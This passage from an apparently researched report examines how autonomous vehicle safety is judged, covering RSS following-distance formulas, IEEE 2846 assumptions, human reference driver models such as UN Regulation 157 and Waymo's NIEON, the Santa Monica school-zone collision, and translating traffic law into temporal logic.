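The proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's strongest braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) show in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can fail when this assumption is false. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a fast car with good brakes can hit a slower one with poor brakes while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the earlier values for response time and acceleration, the formula gives 9.7 metres, but the cars need 11.25. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition that covers such cases. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates near-collisions for testing, also uses two conditions to find the true braking limit, and notes that the original RSS distance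 can be longer than cars need to avoid a crash.

The formula oversimplifies how real brakes behave. Koopman and colleagues note that overheating, puddles, worn tyres, slopes and bends can all weaken a vehicle's braking, while better brakes or tyres may let the car in front stop faster than expected. If engineers assumed an icy hill everywhere, few people would want to use the vehicle. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing driving conditions into small domains, each with its own values, and proving safety within each one. The vehicle may still misjudge which domain it is in. For instance, a car that has just driven onto black ice will briefly use the values for a wet road.

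RSS also assumes that the measured gap is correct. If the sensors measure 26 metres when the gap is 20, the vehicle in the example classifies the situation as safe and does not brake. If they miss the car in front altogether, the vehicle has no gap to assess.

Other people's misconduct causes a different kind of failure, because a vehicle that complies perfectly with RSS can still be in a crash. RSS then classifies the vehicle as blameless, even if its passenger is injured. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes RSS as a behavioural contract, which guarantees joint safety only if everyone follows it. Developers can build such a contract into new vehicles, but the human drivers already on the road have not agreed to follow it.

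RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians, with different values. It lets a vehicle pass someone standing on a residential street if the vehicle can stay outside a 50-centimetre radius around them. This assumes that the pedestrian takes half a second to respond and accelerates and decelerates at 2 m/s². For a pedestrian running at 10 kilometres per hour, the 2017 paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but its stated values produce only about 5 metres.

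The larger judgement is who has priority. The pedestrian has it on a residential street, but at a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the vehicle has it and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out there too late for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS. A jury asked what a reasonably careful driver would have done might disagree, for example if the pedestrian was a six-year-old looking the other way.

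### A child behind a van

Mobileye gives a crowded school drop-off zone as an example for the fourth rule, because drivers there slow down for children they cannot see. How much to slow down depends on what the vehicle assumes about a hidden child. Suppose a van double-parked beside the school is 1.5 metres from the vehicle's path, and a child walks out at 1.5 metres per second just as the vehicle reaches the end of the van. The child enters the vehicle's path one second later. The vehicle takes half a second to respond, which leaves half a second to brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it can stop in that time only if it was travelling at 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) or less.

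A child who runs out at 3 metres per second reaches the vehicle's path after half a second, before the vehicle has begun to brake, so no speed is low enough to guarantee that the vehicle will have stopped by then. The vehicle could leave more room beside the van, if the street is wide enough, or assume that children do not run out there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues refuse to assume the worst about every hidden spot because the vehicle would then drive far too defensively, so they need further assumptions about what the obstacle may be hiding.

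### The rules in a logic of obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found other gaps when they translated the prose rules into a logic of obligations. Ordinary temporal logic can express that a car will change lanes, but not that it ought to. In the logic they chose, Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a car ought to ensure something if all of its best available actions guarantee it. An action is best unless some alternative gives better results whatever other road users do.

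The rule against hitting anyone from behind has at least two translations. Let α be the vehicle and φ a collision with the car ahead:

- ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ] means that the vehicle ought to ensure that no such collision happens.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]] means that the vehicle ought to ensure that it does not deliberately bring one about.

Here ⊙ stands for "ought", *cstit* for "sees to it that", and *dstit* for seeing to something that the vehicle could have left undone. Once a collision is unavoidable, the first obligation disappears, whereas the second remains and the vehicle satisfies it trivially. The two also differ long before a crash, because no action now can guarantee a long drive without a collision. A vehicle would therefore keep violating the first obligation, but it can satisfy the second by choosing a best action that leaves a safe future possible.

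The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" caused more trouble. If four drivers at a junction all wait to be given the right of way, they all obey the rule and nobody moves. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty on the group to let somebody go. Under their first translation of the rest of the rule, a car sliding unavoidably into the junction on a wet road could avoid "taking" the right of way only by making everyone else give way. They replaced that translation with a duty not to proceed unless others have granted the right of way.

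They considered the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents too vague to translate. But the 2017 paper defines evasive manoeuvres mathematically, so the fifth rule, on avoiding accidents, is vague mainly in its prose wording.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism is that RSS allows a vehicle to facilitate other people's accidents, because it considers only pairs of vehicles that include the vehicle itself. Suppose that a vehicle brakes repeatedly for no reason, the car behind brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. The first vehicle has not hit anyone, and RSS does not require it to prevent a collision between the other two. In the logic, however, failing to refrain from causing an accident, when one could have refrained, is equivalent to causing it.

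This conclusion depends on treating the absence of a duty as a permission. A defender of RSS could reply that it sets minimum requirements and that traffic law already deals with needless braking. But a vehicle could then comply with RSS and still fail to take reasonable care, which weakens the claim that RSS interprets the duty of care.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour in IEEE 2846

Mobileye wanted regulators to choose the values, and an industry group took up part of the work. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published the group's standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. About 30 organisations contributed, drawing on RSS among other sources. Jack Weast of Intel, who chaired the group and co-wrote the 2019 analysis with Koopman, said in Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, "We had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety."

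According to an overview of its nearly final draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard then lists, for a set of common scenarios, the properties of other road users' movement that a safety model must make assumptions about. The overview gives these examples.

| Scenario | What the model must assume about others |
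|---|---|
| Following another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Greatest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving with someone close behind | Greatest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time of the follower |
| Approaching a pedestrian who is crossing | Highest speed, quickest change of direction, longest response time |
| Approaching a junction with a blocked view | Greatest acceleration and braking, quickest change of direction |

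The standard does not set the values. For example, it includes the assumption that a pedestrian's speed will not exceed *v*max, but gives no number for *v*max. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. In January 2022 the working group knew of only two such numbers in regulation. German rules allowed manufacturers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and UN Regulation 157 classed braking harder than 5 m/s² by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre.

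Published measurements do not settle the values either. In IEEE's literature review, one source reported that people crossing illegally at junctions averaged 1.8 metres per second and reached 4.6, while other sources gave a maximum of 12.4, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. At 4.6 metres per second, the child behind the van would reach the vehicle's path in a third of a second. The definition does not determine which figure to use. Read literally, it also covers more behaviour as companies collect more data, because a large fleet can measure how often very rare events happen.

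An amendment, listed as 2846a-2025 on the standard's page (IEEE, 2022), has since added lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. According to a status report from IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and the formal version was due that summer. The eight companies with votes in the working group at that time included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye or Intel. A companion document, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 and describes how developers can find and validate values or ranges for the assumptions, which suggests that the standard does not supply the numbers itself.

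According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Li and colleagues add that it contains no test of conformity, does not specify how the vehicle itself should behave, and does not ensure that two conforming vehicles are safe together. Suppose one company's vehicle assumes nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s², and another company's vehicle brakes at 10 m/s². Both companies have made the assumptions the standard requires. But if the first vehicle is following 25.7 metres behind the second when the second makes an emergency stop, they collide at nearly 5 m/s.

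Testing every vehicle against a common reference does not guarantee that the vehicles are compatible with each other, as Li and colleagues show with a simple geometric example. Suppose two points are compatible if they lie within a distance δ of each other. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be compatible with it and still be up to 2δ apart. Li and colleagues suggest that a regulator publish a set of reference vehicles and admit a new vehicle only if it would be compatible with any other vehicle that might pass.

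### Safety against traffic flow

Longer gaps leave room for fewer vehicles. If 5-metre cars travel at 15 metres per second with gaps of 25.7 metres, about 1,760 pass a given point in an hour. With gaps of 15.0 metres, about 2,700 do. Assuming braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² therefore reduces the capacity of a full lane by about a third. *Vision Zero* argues that RSS can preserve traffic flow because it restrains drivers only when they are too close and does not lower speeds everywhere. That may be true on a half-empty road, but in dense traffic many drivers are too close by RSS's measure.

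Few studies have measured the trade-off. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, a road study that Tongji University posted in 2025, treats the original RSS distance as overly conservative. The researchers changed the formula, including its maximum-acceleration assumption, aiming to shorten the gap without reducing safety. They then compared the two versions in car-following situations recorded on Shanghai freeways. In the worked example, dropping the assumed acceleration would shorten the distance by about 4 metres.

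*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) compared RSS spacing with fixed separation distances for simulated air taxis. When one aircraft broke the speed limit, RSS prevented every collision in groups of two to eight aircraft. However, RSS required larger gaps between arrivals and longer flights than fixed separations of less than 800 metres did. Roads have junctions, pedestrians and human drivers, so the size of the effect there could be quite different.

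RSS is still in use, and researchers are still adapting it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to vehicles that do some of their computing remotely. If a slow connection added 0.2 seconds to the response time in the worked example, the safe gap would grow by almost 5 metres.

Many researchers now estimate the values from recorded traffic instead of fixing them beforehand. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting other vehicles' movements, infers acceleration and braking limits from past trajectories and distinguishes motorways from city streets, partly to avoid excessive caution. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* fits the RSS values to ordinary human driving, without relying much on crash data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does similar work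 for the assumptions in IEEE 2846. *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, posted by Tongji University in 2025, calibrates RSS for encounters with pedestrians in Shanghai.

Recorded traffic can show how hard people usually brake and how closely they follow. But many people follow too closely, so a vehicle with values fitted to typical driving may do the same, whereas the standard in British and UN rules is a careful and competent driver. Even if recordings show that one driver in a thousand brakes harder than 8 m/s², a regulator or a company still has to decide whether the vehicle may ignore such braking.

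## Can a model of a careful human driver serve as the yardstick?

A regulator can ask what a careful human driver would have done, instead of listing assumptions about how other people brake and walk. Engineers try to answer this with a reference driver model, a simulated human who notices danger, reacts after some delay and brakes with a certain force. They take a recorded or invented conflict, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, and run it once with the automated driving system in control and once with the simulated human. If only the system crashes, it has done worse than the benchmark. If both crash, the engineers can class the crash as one that a careful driver could not have prevented. The comparison is useful only if the simulated human drives as a careful human would.

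### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the rule on automated lane keeping, offers two models of a careful human driver as guidance. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both against real drivers. The models can brake but not steer, and they cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, and the car ahead brakes.

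The regulation's "competent and careful" driver model works with fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the simulated driver goes through these steps:

1. It ignores the car while the car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the car strays further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
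3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Otherwise it waits until the time falls that low.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves quickly into its lane. During the 1.15 seconds before the simulated driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. Slowing to the other car's speed uses up another 9.5 metres. The simulated driver therefore crashes if the gap was under 21 metres when the other car strayed too far, and an authority that relied on this model would excuse an automated driving system for crashing in the same situation. A driver who began braking half a second sooner would have needed only 16 metres.

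The Fuzzy Safety Model, the regulation's alternative, predicts where the two vehicles are heading and grades the danger with two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how far the situation has departed from careful, defensive driving. When only this score is above zero, the simulated driver brakes in proportion to it, up to a comfortable 4 m/s² at a score of 1. The second score rises above zero when a crash is imminent, and the braking can then reach 6 m/s². The simulated driver can therefore slow down early instead of waiting for an emergency.

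Regulation 157 does not explain the threshold model's numbers, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background to them.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of the two models, which used drone footage of ordinary driving on German motorways. To test the models in emergencies, they used data from SHRP2, an American project that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving cars fitted with cameras and radar.

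A search of the SHRP2 records found 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of which ended in a crash. An earlier project reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, dropping events in which, for example, the driver was distracted, steered instead of braking, or was never in much danger. Olleja and colleagues removed another 13, mostly because the video was too poor to reconstruct the other car's path, and used the remaining 38.

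They then removed the human reaction from each event by making the car hold a constant speed from the moment the driver's deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s². Each model took over as soon as it called for braking, whether that was before or after the human had braked. The other car always followed its recorded path. When neither the driver nor a model braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

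| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s after the human | 0.7 s before the human |
| Share of braking that began while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 events. All three of its crashes involved a car moving sideways fast, and the model does not take sideways speed into account. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane is about half a metre from the lane marking when it has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre. If it drifts at 0.4 metres per second, it has about reached the marking by the time the simulated driver is ready to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is well over a metre past the marking by then.

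The fuzzy model braked before the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of those it braked more than two seconds earlier. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. The earlier study of German motorways also found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lanes.

Three crashes are not many, and the comparison favours the humans because the sample contains only events in which the human avoided a crash. But leaving crashes out can't have helped the humans much, since fewer than 0.5 per cent of the original 685 cut-ins ended in one. Other features of the sample probably made the human drivers look worse. Two thirds of them were under 35. Near-crashes in SHRP2 were also identified mainly by harsh braking or swerving, which would have missed drivers who saw trouble coming and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues could not establish the overall bias, but they believe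 their drivers were about average or somewhat less safe. If so, a competent and careful driver should have braked sooner than they did, whereas the threshold model braked later.

The study has other limits. The researchers reconstructed only two vehicles in each event, so some drivers may have braked for something else. They did not estimate injuries, and they tested only cut-ins.

A cautious benchmark also has drawbacks. If a neighbouring car drifts slightly, steadies, and two seconds later swerves across, the fuzzy model will have slowed at the first drift and will avoid the crash. A careful human might reasonably ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the swerve. A regulator using the fuzzy model would class the crash as preventable and fail a vehicle that had driven as well as a careful human. Some people would welcome the stricter test, but it goes beyond the regulation's wording.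 A manufacturer might also pass it by building a vehicle that brakes for every wobble in the next lane, which would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

Olleja and colleagues suggest giving both models some measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed. They also want regulators to check any such model against real crashes and near-crashes, comparing when it brakes as well as whether it crashes.

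### Starting the clock at a surprise

The robotaxi company Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo decides when this driver reacts.

In published experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the time gap between the cars was shorter at the start of braking, and this gap explained 88 per cent of the variation. A fixed reaction time, such as the influential proposal of 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event, would be simpler but would not capture this variation.

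Deciding when to start timing the driver's response is also hard. Suppose a car approaches from a side road at a steady speed and fails to give way. The driver on the main road can see it the whole time, and no sudden movement marks a starting point. Engström and colleagues start timing at the first evidence that conflicts with what the driver expected. In this case, that is when the other car can no longer brake comfortably for the junction. Evidence then builds up until the driver is convinced that a crash is coming and acts.

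To turn this into numbers, two people watched SHRP2 videos of rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They marked the first surprising evidence, *T*₁, and the point *T*₂ at which the danger had become clear. The difference between the two is the ramp-up time. A straight line fitted to 36 events gives

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × (*T*₂ − *T*₁),

with all times in seconds. If the danger is clear at once, the modelled driver responds after 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become clear, the response comes after 1.57 seconds.

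The formula still rests on several judgements. The annotators had to decide which brake lights ought to surprise a driver, and they counted those on an open freeway but not those of a car approaching a red light. For *T*₂ they used the moment when the image of the car ahead was growing at 0.05 radians per second in the driver's view, a value that Engström and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Expectations also differ between places, so French and American drivers may react differently to the same manoeuvre. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes ways to compute surprise from models of road users' behaviour, which could replace some of the hand annotation.

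Waymo also decides how good its modelled human driver, NIEON, should be. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a pass criterion that compares the company's system with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. The testers set how strict the criterion is by choosing NIEON's response time. Lowering the 0.63 in the formula has much the same effect as picking a quicker percentile of the human population.

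Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports a comparison based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The company simulated the conflicts with either its own system or NIEON as the driver who had to respond. NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, while Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers get tired and look away, and Waymo describes NIEON as a driver who "simply does not exist in the human population". But NIEON is exceptional only in its attention, and is not modelled as especially skilled at keeping out of dangerous situations.

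### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo used a model of an attentive human to defend its vehicle after the collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 am, the vehicle, a Jaguar, dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north along 24th Street. The day was clear and dry. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign by the school. According to the NTSB, a 9-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle on the kerb side, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Jaguar was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, just past the end of a 15 mph zone.

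The vehicle braked and hit the girl near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee assisting the vehicle remotely from Michigan called the emergency services.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, presumably NIEON, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A vehicle has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the quicker reaction may well have spared her a serious injury.

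Waymo's post gives the modelled impact speed but not the response time or braking used to calculate it. By a rough calculation, if the vehicle and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s², the vehicle hits the girl at 6 mph and the modelled human hits her at 14 mph because the human responds only about 0.3 seconds later. A modelled human who responded a tenth of a second sooner would have hit her at about 12 mph.

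Philip Koopman, who has proposed holding a "computer driver" to a human driver's duty of care, raised a more basic objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human*. He argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted beforehand to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He noted that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video so people could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

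The speeds that Waymo published give Koopman's objection some support. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a vehicle's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. In Santa Monica the reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. A vehicle arriving at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl, because 15² is only 225. The modelled human could have stopped from about 13 mph, assuming a response time of 0.7 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². Both estimates depend on the girl coming into view at the same distance. She had also nearly crossed the vehicle's path, since she came from its left and it hit her with its right side, so a vehicle arriving a moment later might have missed her.

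None of this proves that 17 mph was careless. The limit was 25, and plenty of human drivers would have gone faster. But NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which gave a driver reasons to slow down. It opened its investigation on 28 January to examine, among other things, how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and how the vehicle responded after the impact. In early September 2026, the NTSB's account was still the preliminary one of 3 March, which did not state a probable cause.

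### Where the replay begins

Waymo and Koopman could both be right, because their comparisons start at different moments. Waymo's starts when the girl comes into view and puts the simulated human in a vehicle already doing 17 mph, so it compares only how quickly and how hard each driver brakes. Koopman's starts a street earlier, when a driver could still choose a lower speed. The UN models share Waymo's limitation, because they also start with a speed that the modelled driver did not choose. A vehicle that habitually drives too fast past schools could therefore outperform the simulated human in every replay.

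The surprise model cannot easily make up for this. Engström and colleagues apply it only once a conflict exists, since before then nothing requires an immediate response. Choosing what the modelled driver expects also partly decides what counts as careful driving. If the driver expects nobody to step out of the queue, the girl is a surprise and the response time is measured from when she appears, but a driver who expects children to step out at drop-off time has already slowed down. Recordings of reaction times do not show whether reasonable care requires a driver to expect this.

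Waymo recognises that avoiding a conflict is different from reacting to one. *Benchmarking AV Safety* reports that in an earlier simulation of the Chandler crashes, the company's system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. Waymo also uses other acceptance tests alongside the comparison with NIEON. So its vehicles may well be good at avoiding conflicts, but outperforming NIEON doesn't show that they are.

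### Attempts to model anticipation

Researchers have recently tried to include what happens before an emergency in the test. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests for treating good driving as little more than not crashing. Its example is a vehicle that parks across two spaces, which harms nobody but is not competent driving. The paper proposes scoring each driving skill on ten characteristics, including anticipation, caution, patience and responsiveness. The pass marks would come from data on "optimal driving", which somebody would first have to identify. The paper leaves demonstrating the model in simulation and adapting it to each country's road rules to future work.

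In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced ReD ("reference driver"), a successor to NIEON. NIEON's main contribution was to model when a driver reacts. ReD also models whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both, and how that choice changes as events unfold. Waymo says ReD can also model "proactive avoidance", meaning how a competent driver foresees a risk and stays out of the conflict. ReD runs without human annotators, so the company can apply it to thousands of scenarios. Outsiders can use the research code for non-commercial purposes.

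The published basis for ReD is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low over time. The paper's simulated driver estimates another vehicle's distance from how large it looks, and its approach from how fast that image grows. It predicts many paths the other vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Surprise accumulates as the current plan looks worse, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. It chooses that plan by trading off speed, lane position, gentle control, safety margins and the severity of any collision.

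Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, and a car turns out of a side road without giving way. They tuned the model by hand on the first two. In the third, with the same settings, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human drivers'.

The model also reproduced human failures. Most people in a driving simulator crashed when an oncoming car headed towards them at a shallow angle, apparently because they could not tell which way it would go. The model crashed in about 82 per cent of its runs, and in about 52 per cent when the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans. At the junction, both the humans and the model often hit a car that turned right on red without stopping. A version of the model that did not assume other drivers would follow the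 rules avoided nearly all of those crashes.

This realism is what psychologists want, but it creates a difficulty for regulators, because the more faithfully a model reproduces ordinary people in a simulator, the more of their crashes it will class as unpreventable. Someone still has to decide which human weaknesses a careful driver may have, even if the law requires competence rather than perfection and nobody can evaluate every escape route in a second. Slow planning under pressure is probably one of them, but it is less clear that a careful driver would assume that a car approaching a red light at full speed will stop.

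There is also less evidence for proactive avoidance than for reactions. In simulations with a restricted view, the model's preference for gathering information changed its behaviour substantially. But all three comparisons with humans involve another vehicle doing something unexpected. None involves a pedestrian hidden behind a car, so they cannot show how fast a careful driver would have gone along 24th Street.

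### Tests with a hidden hazard

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for hidden hazards. The test inserts a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded traffic. This added road user stays out of sight until one chosen moment and would reach a reference vehicle at another. The time between the two is the reaction window. A two-second window and a half-second window can lead to the same point of collision, so researchers can vary the warning time alone.

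For each encounter, a program searches up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and swerving for one that avoids a crash. If a manoeuvre begun when the hazard appears would work, the encounter is labelled "Reactive". If the program finds a safe manoeuvre only by starting earlier, as if the parked cars were transparent, the encounter is labelled "Anticipatory". A benchmark like NIEON can distinguish good from bad driving in Reactive encounters. In Anticipatory ones, drivers who wait for the hazard to appear will probably crash however well they react, so a crash would not count against the vehicle in a test of reactions.

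The labels identify cases where reacting is not enough, but they do not specify how slowly a careful driver should have approached. The program has the hidden person's exact position and the time they will emerge, while a driver on a real street can only suspect that someone is there. The label also depends on the reference vehicle's speed, so an encounter that is Anticipatory at 30 mph may be Reactive at 15 mph.

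Extra warning did not help every planner. In matched encounters with cyclists, longer warning windows cut PDM-Closed's collision rate from 59.1 to 5.5 per cent but raised that of LatentDriver, a planner that had learned from data. Ma and colleagues then trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres their program had found. Its collisions with the hidden road user fell by 54.8 percentage points in new Reactive tests, but when nobody was hidden it travelled 12.7 metres less in eight seconds. Slowing down this much may be reasonable beside a school, but it would be a large loss of progress if the vehicle did it on every street.

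A simpler approach is to write the caution in by hand. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a scripted expert driver that produces training examples for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and text into driving actions. The expert slows to a set speed before it reaches a place where its view is blocked. It does the same in a paired control scene, so the examples train the network to slow for the blocked view and not for a pedestrian it could not yet know about. If someone steps out, the expert aims to stop a metre short of them. It then waits until they are 1.5 metres past the middle of its path, plus another half second, before moving off. The expert slows down beforehand, as Koopman asks, but to a speed its designers chose.

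Recordings of human driving might supply that speed. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a "driver foundation model", a large neural network trained on human driving, as a general benchmark. They argue that the UN's threshold model and RSS are too simple, handle only one to three road users at a time and leave out comfort, efficiency and energy use. By January 2026 they had collected more than 7.5 million trajectories from drone videos, covering places such as residential streets, junctions and icy roads. A developer could use the model to estimate how people drive in a given place and weather, then check whether a vehicle's speed or braking fell at, say, the 5th or the 95th percentile. The paper reports no trained model or test results.

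Such a model could show how much people slow down beside a school at drop-off time, which none of the reaction models can. Zhang and colleagues value the drone footage because nothing blocks the view from above, but a driver's caution depends on what the driver cannot see, so they would have to reconstruct each driver's view from the positions of the surrounding vehicles. And if the recordings showed that half of all drivers pass the school at 20 mph and one in twenty at 12 mph, a regulator would still have to decide which drivers were careful.

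## Can traffic laws that call for judgment be turned into logic?

Traffic law already records many decisions about how careful drivers behave, and courts have applied it to particular roads for decades. If programmers could translate it into logic, a computer could check every moment of a drive against it. Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO), for example, combines something measurable with a call for judgment. It requires a following distance that is "generally" large enough for a driver to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes suddenly.

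### From statute to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used four steps to translate this rule and others for German motorways.

1. They collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary, and consulted lawyers.
2. They restated each rule in precise everyday language that a lawyer could check. For the distance rule, they added that a vehicle has a set time to restore the gap after somebody cuts in, which the sentence in the StVO does not mention.
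3. They defined predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a traffic scene, such as "this vehicle is in front of that one".
4. They joined the predicates into a formula of metric temporal logic, a temporal logic in which statements can carry time limits.

The second step needs lawyers. In later work on intersections, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list earlier formalisations of rules on distance, lane changes, overtaking and junctions, but find that only two took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

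With shortened names, the distance rule becomes

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⟹ safe_distance ).

The symbols mean:

- G ("globally"): the statement in brackets holds at every moment until the recording ends
- ∧, ¬ and ⟹: "and", "not" and "if … then"
- P ("previously"): the statement was true one time step earlier
- O[0, 3 s] ("once"): the statement was true at some moment in the last three seconds

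A fourth temporal operator, F ("future"), means that a statement will be true at some later moment. The distance rule doesn't need it, but the rule on making room for a vehicle about to join from a slip road does.

The part "cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)" is true only when a cut-in begins, meaning that the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago. The whole formula means that the distance to any vehicle ahead in the same lane must be safe, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds.

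A monitor is a program that reads the positions and speeds at each time step, works out which predicates are true and evaluates the formula. Suppose a vehicle needs a gap of 11 metres and another car cuts in 8 metres ahead. The monitor reports a violation only if the gap is still under 11 metres after three seconds. A related language, signal temporal logic, also measures by how much a vehicle meets or breaks a rule, as *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* explains. A gap of 8 metres would score −3 and a gap of 15 metres would score +4.

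For the predicate "safe_distance", Maierhofer and colleagues require the same gap as the RSS distance for a vehicle that does not accelerate before it brakes. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the following vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead. If both travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the gap is about 11 metres.

Drivers who follow the two-second rule of thumb would leave 60 metres at that speed. Much of the difference comes from the reaction time, since the formula would give 32 metres if it were one second. The statute fixes none of these values, and it is doubtful whether a German court would accept 11 metres at motorway speed as sufficient, however quickly the computer reacts.

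Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings, each lasting a few seconds, of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all on German motorways. About 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits, and only 37 per cent obeyed all the rules tested. Because the monitor's calculations used a computer's reaction time for these human drivers, probably fewer than 63 per cent could have stopped in time.

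### What "generally" leaves open

Maierhofer and colleagues say traffic law is vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. Autonomous vehicles record their surroundings, so the researchers think precise rules make sense for them. This argument is fair for distances and speeds, but better recordings would not settle which situations the word "generally" excludes, because, as Hart pointed out, lawmakers leave such cases undecided.

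*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023) includes several attempts to deal with words that call for judgment. In one, Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a carmaker, a software company and a law firm on the StVO's rules for motorways. They wrote two versions of each rule, one that detects only clear compliance and another that detects only clear violations.

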